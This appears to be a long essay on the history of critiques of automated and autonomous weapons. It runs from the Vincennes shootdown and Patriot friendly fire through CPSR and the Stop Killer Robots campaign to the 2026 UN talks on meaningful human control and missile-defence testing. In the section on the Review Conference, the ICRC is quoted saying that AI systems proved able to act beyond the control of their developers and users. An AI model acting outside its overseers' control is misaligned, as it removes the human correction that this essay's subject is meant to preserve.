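The Navy also judged the two captains differently. Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently given what he had been told. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports that investigators of the 2024 shootdown found the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and concluded that action at several levels could have prevented it.

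Command and training failures were therefore the main causes, and faulty equipment made the error easier to make. Long use had not made the combination of ship, crew and strike group dependable, which weakens the argument that an established record is enough. But this failure was preventable, so it is poor evidence of a permanent limit. The Navy could have held more joint exercises, and it could have repaired the identification equipment or restricted the ship's role until the equipment was fixed.

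### Counting the times nothing went wrong

Defenders can fairly object that official inquiries follow accidents, so a list of inquiries omits the times the same systems worked. The Defense Science Board called Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a "substantial success", crediting it with eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. Weighing such successes against the failures requires knowing how many times the system could have made the mistake in question.

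The U.S. Army Research Laboratory says that 18 per cent of engagements in 2003 were friendly fire, a rate it calls unacceptable. The figure matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements, if the other nine were against missiles. With so few cases, the result is statistically compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent, even if the engagements were independent of one another.

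That rate describes what happened when a battery fired. A pilot's chance of coming under fire on each flight past a battery would be far smaller, because the denominator would include all the friendly aircraft that passed safely and so be far larger than 11. Neither figure measures how well Patriot protected people on the ground, which requires knowing how many missiles a battery should have stopped.

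*Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports an analysis by Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that the Iraqi missiles of 2003 were slower and easier targets than Scuds. Patriot also failed against Iraqi cruise missiles. Its success rate in 2003 is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a harder attack.

Even the number of Patriot successes in 1991 is disputed. In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues compared the Army's scores with an analysis of television footage by two MIT scientists. They found "an absolute contradiction" between the two, and judged the technical objections to the video analysis largely unconvincing. An agreed total would still need to be broken down by software version and hours since restart, because a hundred successes by batteries that had been running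 for two hours would not show that a battery could track a Scud after running for a hundred hours.

The Vincennes inquiry's figures show that the apparent rate of wrongful shootdowns depends heavily on which flights are counted. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week of July 1988, so one wrongful shootdown looks extremely rare. But most of those aircraft never approached a warship in battle. In the month before the accident, American ships issued 150 challenges to aircraft, of which 125 were to Iranian military planes and two were to airliners. A crew with that experience had good reason to expect a military plane and very little practice with airliners.

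The closest comparison would be with other unidentified aircraft that approached American ships during surface fighting with Iran. Fogarty's report describes one earlier day of such fighting, 18 April 1988, when USS Wainwright fired at and damaged an Iranian fighter that had ignored repeated warnings. Two days of fighting are far too few to establish an error rate.

A useful record would cover every friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft or missile that came within range while a crew thought an attack likely. For each one, it would include whether the crew identified it correctly, how long they had to do so, and which equipment and software they were using. It would also include near misses, such as the second fighter over the Red Sea. The armed forces could compile much of this from recordings like those that showed Flight 655 climbing, but they would have to keep and study the recordings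 from days when nobody fired.

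## 1989–2013: From Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

CPSR peaked in 1988–89, around the time the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, with 3,100 paying members in 21 chapters, according to Finn and DuPont. Its members had spent years studying how people and computers make decisions with too little time, so they were well placed to lead a campaign against autonomous weapons. But CPSR had lost about a third of its members by 1991, and other people led the campaign that took shape two decades later.

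### How CPSR moved away from weapons

The end of the Cold War removed much of the fear that had brought people to CPSR. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, whose "Doomsday Clock" shows how close it thinks the world is to catastrophe, moved the clock from six minutes to midnight to ten in 1990 and to seventeen in 1991, the furthest from midnight it has ever been. Arguments about the reliability of military software became less persuasive. Foundation grants dried up, and CPSR risked being unable to pay its staff. Gary Chapman, its executive director since 1985, left, and it couldn't afford to replace him immediately.

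CPSR already had another subject, computers and civil liberties. In the mid-1980s, Chapman and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and happened to receive good articles on it. CPSR's early work in this area used its old methods. Members studied the FBI's plan to upgrade a national crime database and argued that, besides threatening privacy, the system was too unreliable and might produce false matches. According to Eric Roberts, later CPSR's president, the FBI dropped a proposal to track people who had not been charged with any crime, and CPSR's report received public credit for the decision.

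In 1990 the new Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned for freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000 with help from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and an anonymous donor. It was the largest donation in CPSR's history, and CPSR had to spend it on civil liberties. Finn and DuPont think it probably saved the organisation from financial collapse. CPSR announced the gift in its newsletter, and military computing had almost disappeared from the next issue.

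Several long-standing members objected before a leadership retreat in February 1991. Jeff Johnson, a board member, thought it was wrong to assume that world events would end interest in military computing. Suchman wrote that people alternately called CPSR's course "drift" and "development". Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and former president, complained that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He also suggested splitting CPSR in two.

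The gift changed what CPSR worked on, but it probably didn't cause most of the fall in membership. Membership fell to 2,100 in 1991 and 1,800 in 1995, so more than three quarters of the loss had occurred within about a year of the gift, and the decline had begun beforehand. The end of the Cold War and the shortage of money are more likely causes. CPSR lasted until May 2013, but the main offshoots that Finn and DuPont trace, such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center, worked on privacy, not weapons.

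### Chapman on machines that kill

Chapman wrote more directly about autonomous weapons than most of his colleagues. He had served in the US Army Special Forces, where he became familiar with advanced weapons, and then studied political philosophy and military AI at Stanford. *Remembering Gary* (Latella, 2011), a tribute by an Italian computer scientist who had worked with him, quotes several of his articles from CPSR's newsletter.

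In a two-part article of 1985–86, Chapman examined AirLand Battle, an Army doctrine for defeating larger forces through initiative and better information. DARPA was developing a battle-management system to support it. Chapman repeated CPSR's usual argument that AI researchers had succeeded only where conditions stayed within a well-understood range, and that battles do not stay within one. When he read that General Electric was working on a system to handle missing or contradictory information, he replied that a computer that could produce useful analyses without the information "will truly be a marvel".

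He also worried about what automation would do to the people who used it. He cited Vietnam-era National War College studies of high-altitude bombing with only coordinates and electronic information to identify targets. According to these studies, people who kill from a distance, with little or no contact with their victims, are much more willing to call in heavy firepower. Better sensors might not remove this danger, and might even increase it by making distant attacks easier.

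His last argument was about responsibility. "There is no known way to hold a machine responsible for its actions," he wrote. A machine could kill but could not feel remorse or be punished. He returned to the subject in "Thinking About 'Autonomous' Weapons" (1987), where he called it a "monstrous crime" to have a person killed by a machine incapable of regret or empathy, an objection that, like the first, does not depend on the machine making mistakes.

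Chapman did not regard these weapons as a distant prospect. Stanford's *Conclusion*, part of a student project on the subject, cites his estimate that the Pentagon was spending more than $300 million a year on developing them. The same project's *Arguments For* quotes his reply to the claim that machines would spare American soldiers, which was that he thought the policy left soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems".

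In the passages Latella quotes, Chapman hopes that people will "stop and reflect" and devote their skills and money to peace. He does not ask for a ban. These passages come mostly from his conclusions, where a treaty proposal would be likely to appear. But Latella deliberately left out much of the political analysis, so Chapman may have proposed a treaty elsewhere.

The book *Computers in Battle* (1987), which Chapman edited with David Bellin, is subtitled *Will They Work?*, the question CPSR usually asked. Jacky wrote its chapter on Strategic Computing. He describes it as a history of DARPA, the programme's politics and the dispute over it, and does not mention a proposed ban. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had come closer to proposing a ban in 1984, when they argued that nobody should use AI for decisions with potentially devastating consequences, but they appealed to people's judgment and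 did not propose a law. CPSR's early guidelines against lobbying for particular legislation may partly explain this.

### The second movement

Outside CPSR, the physicist Mark Gubrud did think of a ban in 1988, when he was an intern at the Federation of American Scientists in Washington. He recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?* that his task was to propose arms control measures for nanotechnology, and that one of his first ideas, prompted by the Vincennes disaster, was to prohibit machines from deciding to kill. He saw excessive reliance on complex automated systems, under time pressure and with uncertain warnings, as the classic recipe for accidental war. When he talked about banning killer robots, most people stared at him, and military people angrily denied that anyone would consider building them.

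The American use of armed drones from 2001 made the idea seem less far-fetched. In 2004 Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist, wrote in an article that "Autonomous 'killer robots' should be prohibited". In September 2009, Altmann met Noel Sharkey, a roboticist, and the scholars Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow for two days in Sheffield, where the four founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for an international discussion of arms control for military robots, including whether such robots would make armed conflict more likely and whether to prohibit autonomous ones.

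At a conference in Berlin the next year, the committee's members took a firmer position, declaring it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in war. They said that at least one person must be responsible and legally accountable for every such decision.

Humanitarian and human rights organisations then turned the proposal into a public campaign. According to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, representatives of seven groups established the coalition in New York on 19 October 2012, with Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. A month later, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, called for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing mainly that they would be inconsistent with the laws of war and put more civilians at risk.

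The campaign launched publicly in London in April 2013, with ICRAC as a founding member, and 33 organisations sent representatives to a conference there. CPSR dissolved the following month. By July 2014, governments had begun to discuss autonomous weapons, and ICRAC (2014) had moved from requesting a discussion to demanding a treaty that would prohibit them "in all circumstances".

### Looking for the links

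Suchman is the clearest personal link between the two movements. She helped found CPSR and write its critique of Strategic Computing. In July 2015 she signed an open letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Suchman (2015) explained in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* that she signed because she saw no basis yet for believing that machines could reliably identify legitimate human targets, and because she thought the laws of war depend on being able to hold someone responsible. Members of CPSR had published both arguments in the 1980s. Her support shows that a founder of CPSR took her concerns into the new movement, but since she was writing two years after the campaign's launch, it doesn't show that CPSR inspired it.

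She made an exception for some non-human targets, such as incoming missiles with very specific "signatures". The subject of the dispute had changed considerably since the 1980s, when CPSR campaigned mainly against automated missile defence. Her exception is compatible with CPSR's earlier position because a ship's gun defends against missiles of largely familiar types, which engineers can imitate in trials, whereas SDI would have faced decoys and tactics that nobody had seen.

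Another of Suchman's arguments resembles one of Chapman's but may not derive from it. Chapman had warned that giving machines the capacity to kill would probably be as irreversible as the development of nuclear weapons. Suchman urged people to act early because technological projects become harder to undo as money, politics and infrastructure build up around them. She knew CPSR's work from the inside and could have taken the idea from Chapman, but she refers readers to a 1990 article by Callon in *The Sociological Review*. Her notes cite no CPSR publications, and CPSR appears only in the description of her career.

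Chapman died in December 2010, before the campaign existed. He had moved in a circle of disarmament scientists around the Pugwash Conferences, a Cold War scientists' organisation, and had lectured at the circle's courses as late as 2009. Article 36's *UN* (2013) lists Pugwash among the campaign's organisations. This institutional connection is weak, because Pugwash had its own long history in arms control and Latella does not suggest that Chapman influenced its decision to join.

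Altmann could plausibly have encountered the computing critics in Germany through FIfF, an association of computer professionals concerned with peace and social responsibility. But Gubrud mentions neither FIfF nor CPSR when he describes how he and Altmann came to call for a ban. Gubrud traces his own view to the Vincennes and his work on arms control. His view therefore also has its origins in the Cold War, but through a different organisation.

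Human Rights Watch presented its report as part of a debate among "a relatively small community of specialists", including soldiers, scientists, ethicists, philosophers and lawyers. This description is too general to show that CPSR influenced the report.

The scientists' call for a ban looks more like CPSR's work. In ICRAC's *The Scientists' Call* (2012), the signatories speak "As Computer Scientists, Engineers, Artificial Intelligence experts, Roboticists", much as CPSR's members had relied on their profession for authority. By October 2013, the call had 272 signatories from 37 countries (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2013). Just Security's *Scientists from 37 Countries Call for Ban on Autonomous Lethal Targeting* names Mark Bishop, the chair of a learned society for AI, as one of them. But scientists and doctors had issued joint appeals against weapons long before CPSR, so the call's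 form is poor evidence of its origin. Comparing the 272 names with CPSR's archived records might reveal more people who belonged to both movements.

The case for a documented link between the Cold War reliability critiques and the campaign therefore rests mainly on Suchman. There is better evidence that the campaign's founders reached their position by another route, because Gubrud describes that route and Altmann followed part of it with him.

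### What a principle adds to the argument

Finn and DuPont write that CPSR stood out from other anti-nuclear groups because it questioned the reliability of computers as well as the ethics of the arms race. The later campaigners kept a version of this argument. The campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, warns that autonomous weapons could be so fast and unpredictable that conflicts would escalate out of control. It gives equal prominence to accountability, because it is unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander would answer for an unlawful killing.

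Other arguments concern law and dignity. Human Rights Watch later appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that protects people under "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" when no specific treaty applies. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would violate both. Many campaigners consider it an offence against human dignity to let a machine decide who should die.

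In *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay for ICRAC that the committee did not endorse, Gubrud explained why he thought reliability was not enough. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol requires warring parties to distinguish "at all times" between civilians and combatants. This would be difficult for machines, but people also make mistakes in smoke or under fire, and nobody expects them to be perfect. Gubrud compared a 500-pound bomb dropped on a building that might contain civilians with a robot that could recognise people carrying weapons. Even if it was imperfect, the robot might kill fewer civilians. He also imagined a missile that would call off its attack if it detected people near the target. It would probably save lives, but it would in effect be deciding whether to kill.

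Gubrud concluded that if technical faults were the main objection, autonomous weapons would need regulation until they were good enough, not a ban. He therefore wanted the committee to declare human control as a new principle, without claiming to derive it from existing law or prove it scientifically. He expected most people to accept it because they already abhorred the idea of machines deciding to kill. In his later article, he cited a 2013 poll by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, in which Americans opposed autonomous weapons by two to one and military personnel were among the most opposed.

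Like the moral objections that CPSR's members had debated, a principle of this kind still applies if the machines improve. Other parts of the campaign's case are less durable. The claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants weakens as they get better at it, and governments could narrow the accountability gap by making commanders liable for whatever their weapons do. The campaigners mostly changed which arguments came first, since some arguments of the 1980s did not depend on poor technology either. Better computers would not have given Parnas a realistic trial of SDI, and Chapman's point that nobody can punish a machine would apply even to a perfect one.

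The change also had drawbacks. Someone who mainly wants fewer civilian deaths may prefer Gubrud's robot to the bomb. More tests could change that person's estimate of how many civilians would die, but could not settle whether a machine should make the decision. The change also took computer scientists outside their expertise, a complaint Winograd had made about CPSR's work on civil liberties.

Even Gubrud accepted that any credible treaty would have to exempt automatic guns that protect ships and other inhabited places from incoming missiles. He wanted people to supervise these guns continuously and switch them on only after a warning of attack. Abrahamson had suggested something similar for SDI, and Borning had objected that a crisis was the worst time for an accidental activation. That objection is less serious for a gun that can hit only nearby targets. How far the exemption should extend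 is still partly an engineering question, because it depends on how often the weapon is wrong and how much damage it can do.

Gubrud was one of the people who had done most to put a moral principle at the centre of the campaign, but in the *IEEE Spectrum* article he argued that the moral and legal debate had left too little attention for the material dangers of war between automated forces. Rival militaries would design their systems in secret, and nobody could be sure how those systems would behave when they met. The systems might start a war by accident or escalate one before anyone understood what was happening. He doubted that people placed in the network as "fail-safes" would help much, because the weapons might already be fighting by the time someone identified a false alarm. His concern resembles Borning's fear that American and Soviet forces would react to each other's alerts.

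## 2013–2026: Meaningful human control

Anyone who makes human control a principle, as Gubrud wanted ICRAC to do, has to explain how much control is enough. Most later discussion has used the phrase "meaningful human control", which came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) asked for a legal obligation to keep individual attacks under such control. The organisation had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in 2012, and it now presented the ban as part of this wider obligation.

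*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes Article 36's 2013 text as a commentary on a 2011 doctrine note from the British Ministry of Defence. Ministers had already promised that people would stay in control, and one repeated the promise in a June 2013 debate, saying that Britain had no intention of developing fully autonomous weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013). Thomas Nash, Article 36's director, called this an important commitment but told IBTimes UK that Britain risked "sleepwalking" into accepting such weapons unless the government explained what it meant (*Rage Against The Machines*). In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said control had to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer".

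Borning had raised a similar concern in 1987, when he described leaders and officers who would have to decide within minutes from a computer's summary. But Article 36's argument started from British doctrine and ministers' promises, not from missile warning or SDI, so the resemblance does not show that it drew on his work. The closest link is through ICRAC, to which both Gubrud and Article 36's staff belonged, but shared membership does not show that anyone at Article 36 had learned from the nuclear critics.

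### One target every two minutes

Suppose software proposes a target every two minutes, and an operator has to accept or reject it before the next one appears. She sees 240 in an eight-hour shift. If about one in 20 is wrong, she sees about 12 mistakes. If checking a target against a second source, such as a patrol or another sensor, takes ten minutes, she could check only 48, even if she accepted all the others instantly. If she chose those 48 at random, she would catch two or three of the mistakes on average and approve the other nine or ten. No attack happens without her approval, so she is a human in the loop, but few people would call this meaningful control.

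Several writers have tried to define meaningful human control by listing its conditions. In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes called for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, and for accountability for the result. They also wanted users to have accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and its surroundings, and enough time to judge and intervene. Other lists differ in detail but mostly include similar conditions.

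The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took another approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They derived two conditions from a theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if whatever produces it responds to reasons and is in some sense their own. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

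The table applies these conditions to the operator and matches them with the jobs the 1980s critics gave to people: catching errors, supplying context and bearing responsibility.

| Condition | In the operator's case | Job from the 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Fails if she sees only a photograph and a score; a warning about thin evidence would help her choose which 48 to check | Catching errors, supplying context |
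| Time | Fails for at least four targets in five | Catching errors, supplying context |
| Ability to intervene | Partly met: she can reject a target, but perhaps not recall a weapon after launch | Catching errors |
| Accountability | Met on paper, since the log records her approval, but she could not have prevented most of the mistakes | Bearing responsibility |
| Tracking | Fails if a family comes home and nothing stops the strike | Catching errors, supplying context |
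| Tracing | May be met by the commander who set the pace, if he knows the error rate | Bearing responsibility |

The philosophers' conditions do not depend on the operator. A sensor that detected the family and cancelled the strike could satisfy the tracking condition without her. The tracing condition draws attention to the commander, who decided that two minutes was enough. One of the judges in Clifford Johnson's appeal had suggested something similar about a president who installs an automatic launch system. The lists require someone to exercise judgment in time to affect the attack, so a weapon could meet the philosophers' conditions without meeting Article 36's.

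Much of this is a more exact version of what the earlier critics wanted. Blair's 24-hour delay was a time condition, and Borning's concern about fused displays involved information. The newer definitions add that users must understand the machine itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' "functional understanding" a key component of meaningful control. The idea of turning all this into a general legal duty for every attack is also new. The earlier critics mostly used the lack of time as a reason not to build a particular system.

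### Appropriate levels of human judgment

A Pentagon directive issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive also has rules on testing, but it differs from Article 36's proposal in its wording on judgment.

"Appropriate" allows the required level of human judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation, and might sometimes permit very little involvement once a weapon is active. A person can also exercise judgment over the use of force without controlling each attack, for instance by deciding to send a weapon into a particular area for an hour. In the example, a commander might argue that he exercised appropriate judgment when he approved the software, the area and the pace, whatever the operator did afterwards, but Article 36 would still ask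 who had judged target 137.

The American wording has an advantage because it does not assume that the last person to touch a button is the one whose judgment matters. Its weakness is that the government using the weapon decides what is appropriate. Britain later moved towards similar language. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, the government called it unacceptable for systems to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Negotiators at the UN talks then combined the two vocabularies in a 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text*, which uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

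### Vagueness, speed and human error

People often complain that nobody knows what "meaningful human control" means. UNIDIR noticed that people soon dropped the end of Article 36's phrase, so control could apply to a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic (IHRC), used the phrase for yet another purpose, making the absence of such control part of the definition of the weapons the two groups wanted to ban.

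Governments disagree about the purpose of the term "meaningful human control". Some want a limit on what weapons may do, and others want a description of good practice. Supporters can reply that law depends on terms such as "reasonable" and "proportionate", which courts and armies make more precise through use, but people broadly agree on the purpose of those terms. Britain accepted before the 2017 talks that a working definition of "human control" was "an essential first step", as Article 36's *UK government* reports. Eight years later, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, delegates were still debating what the draft's version of the phrase meant.

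A more practical objection is that a person may have no time to approve each shot from a ship's automatic guns. The British minister of 2013 answered this by saying that a person always sets the parameters of a defensive system's automatic mode. On this view, people exercise control in advance by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has tried to make such limits precise. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. These objects stay military, whereas a bus that may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers could be full of civilians by the time the weapon strikes. The rule would allow most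 missile defence, and it is clearer than any general standard of control. However, it protects people only if the machine identifies targets correctly, and it would not have helped the aircrew whom Patriot batteries killed in 2003, because the computer mistook their jets for permitted targets.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the strongest advocate of the objection that people make mistakes too. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers commit crimes out of fear, anger and revenge. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it could wait for more certain information before firing, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that would compare each proposed attack with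 written rules and block any that broke them. He claimed that robots might do less harm than people, not that they would be perfect.

Arkin used the Vincennes as evidence that a machine could avoid certain human failings, including "scenario fulfillment", the Navy specialists' explanation for the imaginary descent. Gubrud had concluded from the same disaster that machines should not decide to kill. A machine would probably have avoided the mistake about altitude, but a governor applying a rule about unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in battle might still have permitted the attack.

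Smith's problem of specification also applies to the governor, because somebody has to turn "proportionate" or "surrendering" into something a sensor can measure. Learned software may do this better than Arkin's written rules, but its makers would still need evidence that it does so in combat. Every copy of the machine would also share any flaw, whereas soldiers' mistakes vary more from person to person.

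If machines did prove more careful than soldiers, supporters of human control would have to rely on moral arguments like Gubrud's. The philosophers' conditions do not rule out Arkin's robot, since it could satisfy tracking and a commander who understood it could satisfy tracing.

Several governments argue that the existing laws of war are enough because they apply to any weapon. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the recent UN talks, replied that other governments want new rules because the present ones place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, which may leave gaps in accountability. Governments also interpret the existing law differently. A general duty to take precautions does not establish whether two minutes per target is enough.

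### The elements of September 2026

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of governmental experts to agree on the elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the report a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

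In den Bosch presented the result to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the automatic transcript of United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements include:

- a description of lethal autonomous weapons;
- prohibitions and regulations based on the laws of war;
- a requirement of human judgment and control;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life;
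- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The description depends on what a weapon can do. According to the UN transcript of the group's last day, in den Bosch explained that the purpose for which a system was designed does not matter. The description covers a weapon if people name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects belong to it, but not if people have chosen a specific group of targets themselves, such as a particular formation. Patriot would seem to qualify because it has an automatic mode, even when its operators are ordering each launch. These rules might not protect the operator with two minutes per target, because if her software can only propose targets and she approves each one, it is probably not a lethal autonomous weapon in this sense.

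Before the final session, the ICRC had urged governments to keep the draft's practical measures for exercising human judgment and control, as well as a requirement to test weapons in realistic and varied conditions. Several governments were disappointed with the remaining text. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted the loss of some guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France wanted more work on the technical side of testing, on legal reviews of modified weapons and on limits to a system's ability to change its own mission. These details would have determined what a general requirement of control involved.

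States can read even the remaining requirement in opposite ways. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant, direct control. The United States, which had long preferred the term "judgment", praised the same paragraphs as a critical advance. Austria saw the text as the basis for a treaty.

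### Negotiate or develop

The campaigners hoped to turn the elements into law at the convention's five-yearly Review Conference. By August, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states supported a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The resolution called for negotiations on an instrument, but the General Assembly cannot instruct a conference that works by consensus.

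The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked the conference for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

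The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group will work during 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the group is then to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate".

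Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Quoted in ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), it said that concern had grown during 2026 as AI systems proved able to act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them. The mandate's emphasis on applying existing law is closer to what the United States had requested in September than to the ICRC's proposals, some of which go beyond that law.

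Opponents of a binding treaty give different reasons. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for more time, specialist subgroups, and voluntary exchanges about how states already apply the law. India, which campaigners count among the opponents, wanted to protect legitimate research and account for countries' different security situations. Turkey said plainly that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument.

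On the other side, Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues, and that without a common rule each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa thought more than a decade of talks justified a negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept non-binding parts alongside it. Brazil's ambassador complained at the end of the Review Conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

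Supporters of a treaty could leave the convention and negotiate through the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots suggested this before the conference, in case it failed to reach consensus. South Korea and Japan want the major military powers to stay in the process, and even South Africa, which favours negotiations, warned against moving the talks elsewhere. A treaty agreed without the United States and Russia could define human control much more strictly, but it would not bind those two countries, whose weapons helped prompt the demand for a treaty.

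## 2001–2026: Testing weapons that cannot be tried in a real war

The Red Cross wanted governments to agree that autonomous weapons need tests in realistic and varied conditions. The United States has had a similar rule for its own weapons since 2012. But it had already deployed a national missile defence before finishing the tests, and in 2026 it faced a supplier in court that considered its own AI too unreliable to control weapons. In each case, officials had to explain why anyone should trust a weapon before its first real use. Some repeated the answers SDI's defenders gave in the 1980s, while others argued about who should decide.

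### Missile defence after SDI

In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the armed forces to field a limited missile defence, starting in 2004. Ground-based Midcourse Defense has interceptors in Alaska and California that would collide with warheads coasting through space. It is meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, a much smaller task than SDI's. Crews installed the first interceptor in July 2004. In tests that December and the following February, the interceptor failed to leave its silo. The Pentagon did not test the system against an intercontinental-range target until May 2017.

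The administration argued that a partial defence was better than none and that engineers could improve it while it was in service. The first argument repeated the old reply that an imperfect defence can still be useful. The second was new, because the Eastport panel had wanted more thorough testing and simulation than had ever been done. Early fielding does expose faults in equipment that operators use every day, such as radars and communications, but an interceptor stays in its silo until somebody tests it or a war begins.

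Since 1999 the interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of about 20 attempts. Yet President Donald Trump said in October 2017 that American missiles could knock out an incoming one 97 per cent of the time. A simple calculation produces that figure if a crew fires four interceptors at each warhead and each has a 60 per cent chance of success:

chance that at least one hits = 1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.97

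The calculation assumes that one interceptor's failure does not make another's more likely. If all four interceptors mistake the same decoy for the warhead, they will all miss. The Eastport panel's case for testing battle groups separately made the same assumption about failures in the groups.

The crews in these tests also generally knew roughly when the target would fly, where it would come from and what it would look like. Test ranges need some of this planning for safety, but the advance knowledge removes the difficulty Parnas listed first, an enemy who chooses what to send.

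Halpern, the programmer who defended missile defence in 2005, gave the tests more credit. He argued that treaties and other political considerations had handicapped them so heavily that the successes were impressive, and that an unrestricted system should do far better. He may have been right about the equipment, but lifting restrictions on the defence would not add an adaptive enemy to the tests.

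On software, he relied mainly on the old reply about talent and research. He wrote that companies sell programs with bugs because customers won't pay for anything better, and guessed that a thoroughly debugged copy of Microsoft Word would cost about $2,000 instead of $200. He argued that a government that wanted to survive a nuclear attack could afford the equivalent, as it had afforded the Manhattan Project. He also cited Parnas, who told an interviewer in 1999 that the biggest gains would come from applying existing ideas properly. This is a good argument about coding errors, but more money for debugging would not answer Parnas's main objection, which was that nobody knew what conditions the software should be designed to handle.

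Halpern thought this ignorance mattered less against a poor country, which might be unable to build convincing decoys. He also compared interception with sending a probe to Saturn, since a computer can predict a ballistic missile's course from a few observations. This reply from working precedent has the same weakness as the comparison with the telephone network, because no enemy is trying to make the probe miss. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russian missiles had begun to manoeuvre in flight, and that Ukraine's Patriot crews were struggling to intercept them consistently. Those missiles have much shorter ranges than the ones Halpern was discussing, but they illustrate how an enemy can invalidate a prediction that was sound when engineers made it.

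### Golden Dome

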